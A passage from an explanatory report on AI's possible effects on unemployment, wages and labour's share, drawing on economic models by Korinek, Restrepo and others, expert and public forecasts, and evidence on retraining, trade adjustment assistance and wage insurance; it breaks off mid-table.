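Workers' losses could be harder to compensate if AI is less capable. The economists combined the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's automation and slow re-employment, and assumed that the economy could add capital only slowly. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of that no-AI GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would have used up 84 percent of the extra output.

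Wages depend heavily on how quickly the economy can build computers, data centres and power plants, because capital earns a larger share of the gains when it is scarce. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so this means roughly $65 trillion of additional capital within a few years. By comparison, the largest data-centre companies currently plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at past rates could not supply this much capital, but they expect investors around the world to help finance it. When they make capital much harder to add, GDP rises by only 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent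 higher.

### What the model rules out

The model can't be used to judge whether high unemployment would last, because its assumptions largely rule that out. The normal unemployment rate stays at 3.8 percent whatever AI does, and the economy always moves towards a point where every worker has a place in the remaining tasks. In the long run, the two groups earn the same wage again, and that wage is typically higher because of AI. Korinek and colleagues assume the demand claim is true and ask how bad the transition could be. The model therefore offers no evidence about what happens after 2030 to a pessimist who rejects that claim.

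The model also excludes robots, which is the economists' main reason for stopping at 2030. In the model, displaced office workers can always look for physical work that has not been automated. If robots were taking over warehouse and kitchen work at the same time, fewer of these jobs would be available.

Some of the model's simplifications make the transition look easier than it would be. In the model, an insurance clerk who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but displaced workers often earn less for many years. The model also treats everyone in a group as identical, so it cannot distinguish a 28-year-old software engineer from a 58-year-old secretary.

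Other assumptions in the model probably make unemployment look too high. Displaced workers in the model never stop looking for a job, but many real ones would retire early or otherwise leave the labour force, particularly if retraining places were scarce. If half of the additional unemployed in the extreme scenario stopped searching, the official rate would be about 8.2 percent instead of 11.9, even though the same number of people would be in work. The model also sends young people into the two groups in proportion to each group's size. In the past, new generations have avoided shrinking occupations, which spared many older workers from moving.

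The figure of 11.9 percent also depends heavily on inputs that nobody can yet measure. Korinek and colleagues have some evidence for assuming that changing groups would be harder than normal. Unemployed managers and professionals take jobs outside cognitive occupations only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. Fitting the model to managers and professionals alone would give a search value of about 0.09. The extreme scenario instead uses 0.04, which is an assumption about what would happen if millions of people searched at once.

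Eighteen economists outside the project, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, commented on a draft, and Anthropic published some of their objections alongside the scenarios. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the results. The company has a commercial interest in people's beliefs about how powerful AI is, and the starting estimate of AI's reach comes partly from records of how people use Claude. But the project's economists list their assumptions and equations in full, so anyone who distrusts the inputs can change them.

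### Whether layoffs could spread through lost spending

Korinek and colleagues also leave out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses. Suppose firms lay off 100 people who each earned $50,000, and each of them spends $25,000 less as a result. Shops and other businesses lose $2.5 million in sales. If every $100,000 of sales supports one job, another 25 people are laid off, and they cut their spending too. If each round of layoffs is a quarter the size of the one before, 133 jobs are lost in total instead of 100.

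But if AI does the work for $15,000 per job, the employers save $3.5 million, which goes to customers through lower prices or to owners through higher profits. Total spending falls only if those customers and owners spend less of the money than the workers would have. Wealthy shareholders usually save more of any extra income than clerks do, so some loss of demand is plausible when the gains go mainly to profits.

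Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would keep automating even if they could see that they were destroying their own market, because each firm keeps all of its savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales. In their illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, a displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Replacing one $50,000 worker saves her employer $35,000 and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000, or $17,500, in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, her employer loses only $1,750 of those sales.

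In the model, each further task is harder to hand over to AI. The employer keeps automating until converting the next task would cost $33,250, which is the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. If the ten firms could decide together, they would stop at $17,500. They therefore automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their joint profits, and the owners lose along with the workers. A single firm in the market would not over-automate, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

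This explains why foresight alone might not restrain firms, but it does not show that layoffs would lead to more layoffs. In the basic version of the model, firms produce the same amount however little customers spend, and prices fall until everything sells, so lost demand reduces profits without causing a second round of layoffs. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their profits this way, though the more owners spend, the less automation reduces demand.

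Investors have taken the idea of a spiral seriously. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which mass white-collar layoffs cause spending and profits to collapse. The scenario circulated widely and added to a fall in software shares. The Reuters commentary *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* argues in response that layoffs on that scale would make goods and services much cheaper, which would raise the real incomes of everyone still earning. New technology has historically raised GDP.

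The stronger reply is that governments know how to replace missing demand. A central bank can cut interest rates to get households and firms to borrow and spend more, and a government can cut taxes, raise benefits or send people money. During the pandemic, Western governments added stimulus worth more than 6 percent of GDP, and employment recovered quickly. Reuters worries that they would act too late against AI. Inflation after 2021 made voters and officials wary of stimulus, budget deficits are already large, and layoffs spread over several years create less urgency than a virus. Acting late would be a political failure, and a harmful one, because people who lose their jobs in a slump lose far more than those who lose them in good times.

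Stimulus would also reduce unemployment less in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario than in an ordinary recession. Employers in the growing occupations already can't find enough workers in that scenario. Extra spending would create more vacancies and push up pay and prices, but it would not train accountants to work as electricians. It could help firms that still employ people for cognitive work, and stop the layoffs from spreading to restaurants and shops.

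In the near future, demand may be more at risk if AI disappoints than if it succeeds. According to Econbrowser, macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 most often forecast that the next recession would begin in 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI-related spending was the most likely cause. Unemployment could therefore rise because companies had stopped building data centres, even if AI had replaced few workers.

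### Forecasts of the unemployment rate

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei forecast 10 to 20 percent unemployment in one to five years, so the forecast could still come true as late as May 2030. Reaching even 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed Americans than in November 2026. The extreme scenario published by his company's economists would just meet the forecast, while their substantial scenario would fall far short.

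Amodei has since varied his emphasis. In May 2026 he described people concentrating on the 10 percent of a job that AI could not do and becoming far more productive, according to a July article in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, partly because there was no occupation in which Claude could do every task. His forecast, which runs to mid-2027, is compatible with a severe scenario for 2030 because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

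The American public's expectations imply a milder outcome. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The typical estimate for that job search was about eight months. When the economists ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was 4.6 percent unemployment, and half of the results were between about 4 and 6 percent. Respondents did not forecast unemployment themselves in this exercise, and only 3,259 of them answered every question needed for it. About one in ten held views consistent with the extreme scenario.

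Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree more about AI's abilities than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

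*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. It found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive.

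The median economist in that survey expected unemployment of 5 percent in both 2030 and 2050. Karger and colleagues also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Even in that scenario, the median forecast was 6 percent in both years, half of Korinek and colleagues' extreme figure, although the scenario's AI is more capable and includes robots. One reason is that the survey described what AI could do and left respondents to judge how fast firms would adopt it, and many expected long delays.

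The other reason is that the economists expected many people to stop looking for work. If AI advanced that rapidly, they thought the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. Ageing explains part of the decline, but Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of it, or about 10 million workers, to AI. Combining the median forecasts gives a rough estimate that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60 percent to about 52 percent by 2050, while the unemployment rate would rise by only two percentage points. The economists were very unsure, and their combined forecasts gave a chance of about one in seven that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

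## Whether demand for human labour could fail to recover

The projections for 2030 assume that displaced office workers can eventually move into other work that pays well. The strongest case against the adjustment position is that this assumption is wrong. New work replaced automated work in the past because people could do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. If AI and robots could do any task, including tasks nobody has invented yet, as well as a person and for less money, displaced workers would have no well-paid work to move into, however long they had to adjust.

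*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why new kinds of work might not help people once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do. Korinek and Suh divide work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. New jobs, they argue, only recombine such pieces. "Prompt engineering", or writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. A machine that had mastered the pieces could therefore do a new job as soon as the job appeared. Korinek and Suh assume this without testing it, but if they are right, the long record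 of new job titles is weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

### A race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, firms need every task done, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Machines can do all tasks below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises every year. Automation makes production cheaper, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also crowds more people into those tasks. Investment helps workers because it adds machines for the automated tasks, which makes human work scarcer by comparison.

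With the values in their numerical illustration, the relationship is

output = *A* ÷ (*Φ*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *Φ*)² ÷ *L*),

where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the general level of productivity. A worker's pay is the output that one more worker would add. The formula applies until *Φ* reaches *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*), which is 82 percent with their starting amounts of capital and labour. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what a firm would pay to rent a machine instead. The table applies this to their starting values.

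| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 100 | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 80% | 200 | 214 | 119 | 37% |

Pay can therefore fall by 56 percent even while a fifth of all tasks are still done only by people. But if the capital stock doubles over the same period, pay rises by 19 percent.

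Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines reach that point in only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. This last path is the kind of adjustment optimists mean, but it would be harsh because pay would be very low for years.

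If some tasks always remain for people, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. In the model, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that rate it slows wage growth, and above 18 percent wages collapse. These thresholds are high because a highly automated economy in the illustration can grow by 18 percent a year, so investment can keep up with rapid automation.

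Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. When they add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. When they let machines do research as well, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again after a collapse. They think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

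### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AGI exists and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work:

highest hourly pay = computing power needed for an hour of the person's work × price of computing power.

Suppose an AI system rents for $30 an hour and needs ten minutes of running time to give an hour's maths lesson. The AI lesson costs $5, so a human tutor can charge no more than $5 if pupils do not mind who teaches them. She can still earn something because each lesson she gives frees ten minutes of computing for another use.

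Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, the labour share falls towards zero. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ computations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. At that rate, eight billion brains could perform 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as many, and computing capacity would have to double a little over 16 times to match them. But AI may need far less computing than a brain for many jobs, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, so pay in those jobs could fall much sooner.

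Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce more by working as they had before. This is compatible with the collapse in pay in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models make different assumptions about capital before AGI. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers or other capital, so workers who left would lose no capital. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machines, which account for nearly two-thirds of their pay in the illustration, and after the collapse they earn only what people could produce with no machines at all. A real zone without AGI would need land, energy and equipment, and its members would have to bid against AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails when such resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

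### Horses, and the Industrial Revolution in reverse

In the best-known comparison of people to horses, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their role as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms, where tractors eventually replaced them all. A year earlier, he had explained that past experience might mislead because earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over mental tasks, first simple ones and then more complex ones (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

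Rising output per worker does not prove that employers still need the workers. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, made this point by applying the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers, to the switch from horses to tractors. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises until no horses are left.

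According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of radical technological change, but by 1960 they were obsolete for all three. So even if demand for labour has survived decades of new machines, it could still disappear once a machine can do the whole job. Leontief's warning that this could happen to people has not come true so far. It looked most plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but unemployment has generally been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen.

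Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can learn another trade, own shares in the companies that make the machines, and vote. Learning another trade would help much less if machines could learn any trade too. People could still own shares and vote, but these protect their income more than their jobs.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, develops the same idea by comparing AGI with the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and the population grew until pay barely covered survival. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor, because people could build machines much faster than they could raise workers, and average pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Korinek writes output as *F*(*K*, *L*), a function of capital and labour, before AGI and as *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*) under AGI, where *M* is the number of machines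 that can each replace a worker. Adding such machines lowers pay just as adding workers would, unless capital and technology grow enough to compensate. For workers, this would reverse the change the Industrial Revolution brought, because labour would again be easy to reproduce and land or energy would again be scarce.

Wages might even fall below subsistence, the old lower limit on pay. In a poor farming society, hunger reduced the number of workers whenever wages fell that low, which pushed wages back up. Machines need energy but no food, so their number could keep growing even at wages too low for a person to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, benefits or charity.

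### Comparative advantage while computing power is scarce

Many economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade if each does the work it gives up the least by doing, even if one of them is better at everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this principle to AI, which is limited by computing power just as people are limited by time. As long as computing power has more valuable uses, it makes sense to leave some work to people.

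Comparative advantage can leave the maths tutor with work that doesn't pay enough to live on. In an hour, the AI system can give six lessons or complete 60 sets of accounts, while she can give one lesson or complete one set of accounts. The AI gives up ten sets of accounts for each lesson and she gives up only one, so she has the comparative advantage in teaching. If AI time costs $30 an hour, a set of accounts is worth 50 cents and a lesson $5. She therefore earns $5 an hour by teaching, ten times what she would earn by doing accounts. But if her food, rent and other necessities cost $80 a day, she would have to teach for 16 hours a day to pay for them.

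| Rent for an hour of AI time | Most the tutor can charge per hour | Hours of teaching to earn $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $50 | 1.6 |
| $30 | $5 | 16 |
| $6 | $1 | 80 |

Her comparative advantage is the same in every row, but her pay depends on how much other users would pay for the AI's time. In the first row, drug companies might pay so much that nobody would use it for maths lessons. The economics writer Noah Smith had this kind of world in mind when he argued in 2024 that well-paid jobs could survive very capable AI. When he later reposted the argument on Noahpinion as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stressed that he had called this possible, not certain.

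A reply on Noahpinion adds that AI can become exponentially cheaper to produce without its opportunity cost falling. This is true if valuable new uses appear as fast as new chips, and some recent evidence suggests they do. Dwarkesh Patel noted on his podcast that the H100, a popular AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, although better chips had since appeared. But the longer record suggests that the opportunity cost does fall. On the same podcast, the economist Philip Trammell described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of a computation halving every 18 months.

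Another weakness, according to Restrepo, is that Ricardo's theory of trade does not require both countries to specialise. A much larger country makes both goods and sets their relative price, which the smaller one has to accept. An AI economy with enough computing power would be the large country. Korinek observes that horses still have a comparative advantage over people, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

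Comparative advantage protects jobs as long as employers are free to pay whatever the work is worth. It protects wages only while computing power is expensive relative to the things people need to buy, and it does not protect labour's share of income.

### Tasks that hold up everything else

If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a job, the tenth can become more valuable than the whole job used to be, because the work can't be finished without it. This protects wages as well as jobs. *AI May Lift Wages — Then Crush Them, Professors Say* (Spirlet, 2025) reports on a Brookings Institution paper in which AI raises pay at first for a similar reason, then lowers it as automation spreads. How long the protection lasts depends on whether there are still essential tasks that AI can't do. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if enough complex tasks remain and machines don't take them over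 too quickly.

Restrepo expects these bottlenecks to disappear eventually, because automating a task is most worthwhile when it is holding back the rest of the economy. He distinguishes bottlenecks from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and customer support, which the economy can grow without. People could keep some of this work permanently because automating it would never be worth the scarce computing power. But its pay would remain below the cost of automating it, so the people doing it would not share in growth.

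Even while bottlenecks last, the high pay may go to few people. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group can do the remaining tasks and earns more and more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to have a machine do their work. If each new step in automation depends on better algorithms rather than more computers, a specialist can lose her high pay suddenly, on the day AI becomes able to do the last of her tasks. If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo expects a more gradual decline.

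### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers pay for the person doing the work as well as the result. Alex Imas, who now heads research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work the relational sector. His essay *What will be scarce?*, which Fortune (2026) reported on, describes how Starbucks tried to cut staff through automation, decided it was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

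Imas bases his argument on how spending changes as people get richer. He cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and that changing prices explain the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, households will have more to spend on teachers, nurses, therapists and live performers. Imas also reports an experiment in which being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent, apparently because buyers assumed that anyone could produce another copy of the AI-made print.

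This is the best answer to the comparison with horses. A farmer bought a horse's pulling power and did not care what supplied it, whereas a patient may value a diagnosis more when a doctor delivers it. But an experiment with art prints is weak evidence about childcare or nursing. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep a human in most services, and that the argument fails if people value human involvement in too few jobs.

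Trammell raises an objection in a comment on the essay that is harder to answer. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would presumably speed up such inventions, so what billionaires buy today may not show what everyone will buy when they are equally rich. Imas replies that education and care are much larger sectors than the arts. He concedes that the labour share may fall, but not to zero.

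By his count these sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, somewhat under a third of all employees, so they would have to more than triple to employ everybody. If displaced clerks and drivers moved into them faster than demand grew, pay would fall there too. Human contact therefore probably protects a substantial number of jobs for as long as customers prefer dealing with people. It protects wages if customers have enough income from other sources to spend on it, and it protects labour's share of income only if new machine-made products do not attract most of the extra spending.

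### Laws that reserve work for people

A country can also decide to keep people in certain jobs. Current law requires politicians, judges and company officers to be human, and regulations reserve many medical and legal services for licensed professionals. Korinek expects some of these people to become a "human veneer" who mostly pass on an AI's advice. Religious services are safer, because many believers would not accept a machine as a priest.

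Reserving enough work for humans could protect jobs, wages and even the labour share. When Korinek and Suh let a government limit automation in the 20-year scenario, wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The limits begin to bind in year 14 and reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the country forgoes almost all of the output it could have had. The protection lasts only as long as voters accept that loss. Reserving work for humans would also become awkward to defend if, say, AI judges proved fairer than human ones.

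Workers' ability to demand such laws may depend on their economic value. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that workers won higher wages and the 40-hour week because the economy could not run without them. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts for owners of capital and fears a revolt. The state can limit automation, share the gains or repress workers. It chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, and repression allows more automation. In the model, growing automation also makes owners in a democracy more inclined to support a coup. The model is theoretical and not a forecast, but it suggests that legal protection is least secure when workers would most need it.

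### Ageing populations

The demographic argument is that rich countries are running short of workers, so AI will fill gaps rather than push people out. The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market* makes this argument from the viewpoint of the recruitment companies Recruit and Indeed. Because fewer young people are entering the labour force, unemployment does not rise easily even when hiring slows. Health care has accounted for about a third of recent growth in the American labour force. The article warns more about people failing to move to where employers need them than about a shortage of jobs.

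The argument from ageing is convincing for the next decade or so. With fewer new workers, the economy needs fewer new jobs, and employers can cut positions by not replacing people who retire. The argument is much weaker for full automation. In Korinek and Suh's formula, if machines can do 80 percent of tasks and capital has not grown, pay ends up 56 percent below its starting level, or 48 percent below with a tenth fewer workers. Once machines can do every task, the number of workers no longer affects pay in their basic model. Ageing therefore protects jobs, and to some extent wages, until machines can do the work that is short of people. A shortage of carers also gives companies a strong reason to develop machines that provide care.

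### Why unemployment might stay low

The models in Korinek and Suh and in Restrepo have no unemployment, because pay falls until everyone has work. Official statistics might also show little unemployment if demand for human labour declined gradually. The tutor who earns $5 an hour would count as employed. If she decided that $5 was not worth her time and lived on her savings or her husband's pension, she would count as outside the labour force, not as unemployed, unless she looked for other work. She would have little reason to look unless she expected to find something better.

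Many people have already left the labour force without anyone calling it mass unemployment. According to Korinek, the share of American men of prime working age in the labour force has fallen from 98 to 89 percent since the Second World War. Technology is only one possible cause.

High unemployment could still come first under some conditions. A minimum wage above $5 would stop anyone from hiring the tutor for what her work was worth, and benefits that require people to search for work would keep many of them counted as unemployed. A rapid wave of layoffs would also raise unemployment before pay fell. Imas told Patel that a gradual move into worse-paid jobs might be one of the worst outcomes politically. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency, as it did in the pandemic, but a gradual loss of pay may never prompt a response.

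Falling real pay in most occupations, together with falling employment among people of prime working age, would be an earlier warning of a lasting fall in demand for labour than the unemployment rate. In the United States, the share of that age group with a job was steady in November 2026.

### What robots would change

In most optimistic accounts, displaced office workers move into physical work, which includes much of the care that ageing countries need. AGI without good robots would leave these jobs in place and could raise their pay. Korinek thought in 2024 that robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away, so they would arrive after AGI if AGI came soon. In his slides for a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), cognitive work loses value first and physical work follows "soon", once robots can build more robots. He said in an interview,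 *Anton Korinek* (Sablik, 2025), that people were perhaps underestimating robotics, because robots work much better when an advanced AI controls them.

The length of the gap matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to retrain. A 45-year-old accountant who becomes an electrician could have a good second career if capable robots are 20 years away. If they are five years away, she may have to change occupation again soon after she finishes training.

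Robots would probably spread more slowly than software, since somebody has to build each one, so physical jobs would disappear more gradually than office jobs. While some tasks still needed people, robots that built houses, factories and power stations could raise wages, because the added capital would make human labour scarcer relative to capital. Once robots could do every task, one more robot would affect pay as one more worker would. Robots would also make many goods cheaper, so a low wage would buy more than it does now, but they could not make more land. Whether people could live on their wages would then depend largely on how much of the land and energy the machines used.

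## Policies that help workers change jobs

An accountant who wants to become an electrician at 45 needs a course, money to live on while she takes it, and an employer willing to hire a beginner her age. Governments have tried to provide these things to displaced workers for more than sixty years. The results range from large gains to none, and some programmes mainly changed which job seekers got the available jobs.

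### Ordinary retraining

Most public retraining in the United States runs through local job centres, where an unemployed person can search job listings, see a careers adviser or get a voucher for a course. The largest experiment on this system began in 2011, when the research firm Mathematica randomly divided job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. One group could use everything, another could see an adviser but not get a voucher, and the third had only self-service facilities. Thirty months later, people with access to an adviser had earned more than the self-service group, but adding the voucher had made no difference to earnings.

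The voucher experiment is weaker evidence against training than it seems. Many people without a voucher took a course anyway and paid for it another way, so the experiment measured the effect of the voucher more than the effect of training. Thirty months is also a short time to judge the results for someone who spent a year of it in class.

How much retraining raises earnings depends heavily on the subject studied. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. A year of technical courses, including mathematics and science, raised long-term earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while a year of less technical courses raised them little or not at all. The workers chose their own courses, so part of the difference may come from differences between the workers who chose technical courses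 and those who did not.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created a more generous programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. In its later form, TAA paid for a full course of training, supported trainees for up to two and a half years, and helped with moving costs. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers, or roughly $27,000 each.

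The two main evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much working time to training that the programme's net cost to society was $53,802 per participant.

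*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimates how retraining help affects the earnings of workers who lose their jobs. Workers applied as a group, and the Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator. Some investigators approved far more applications than others in the same industry. Suppose two furniture factories close for similar reasons, and a lenient investigator gets one file while a strict one gets the other. Which workers receive help then depends largely on luck, so later differences in their earnings show the effect of the help. Workers who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 while training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to a better job market. The earnings advantage faded in states where training was short.

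Hyman's result deserves more weight than the earlier study's, because people who sign up for a programme may differ in unrecorded ways from those who don't. Participants in the earlier study also finished their courses during the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short for the benefit to appear. But Hyman's comparison measures the combined effect of training and long income support, so it can't show how much the training alone achieved.

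Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) failed mainly because it reached so few people. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that over more than six years, officials approved none of the first 26 applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

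The cause of a layoff would be harder to prove under an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) than under the original. TAA investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate the effect of imports from that of new machinery. An employer who lays off 40 claims handlers may have bought AI software, lost a contract and moved some work abroad in the same year. If the employer stops recruiting instead, there are no laid-off workers to apply.

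### Courses designed around vacancies

In sectoral training, a provider picks an industry that is hiring, asks firms what they need, screens applicants, trains them for a recognised certificate and keeps in touch after they start work. The research organisation MDRC tested this approach with four providers in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio in an experiment called WorkAdvance, which began in 2011. A lottery decided which of about 2,500 qualified applicants got a place.

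In the second year, people who won a place earned about 14 percent more than those who did not. At Per Scholas, which trained people in the Bronx for computer support jobs, the gain was about a quarter, while another provider had little or no effect. Training cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant, far less than TAA. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues later reviewed experiments on several such programmes and found gains from a little over a tenth to about a third. Most of the gain came from people moving into better-paid occupations, where a certificate led employers to consider applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

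Programmes like WorkAdvance are hard to expand. WorkAdvance providers had to screen about five applicants for each one they enrolled, and a government that must help everybody cannot turn away four-fifths of applicants. The approach also depends on providers knowing which jobs will still need people. Training workers for computer support, for example, was an excellent choice in 2012 but is doubtful now.

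### Retraining workers exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied whether retraining works for people whose old occupations AI can partly do. They used records of 1.9 million training periods funded under the main US federal workforce law between 2012 and 2024, and compared each trainee with a similar person who got only job-search help. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Most trainees were not highly paid professionals.

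Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from occupations exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter, and by 2022–2024 the gain had reached $3,000. The economists attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into work that AI affects less, and partly to courses in skills that complement AI. In an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), people who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than exposed workers who took more general training.

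This is encouraging for the clerks and secretaries with the least capacity to adapt, but $12,000 a year is suspiciously large next to an experiment in which vouchers added nothing. The comparison matched people only on what the records contain, and people who enrol in a nine-month course are probably more determined than those who do not. According to the earlier version, the gains came from the years when employers were shortest of workers. If AI displaced millions of people at once, trainees would finish their courses in a much worse job market, and there might not be enough course places for everyone.

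### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay cut that a displaced worker takes in a new job. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to training. If the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, the government paid half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total.

Take a worker who earned $50,000 before her factory closed.

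| Pay in the new job | Insurance payment per year | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
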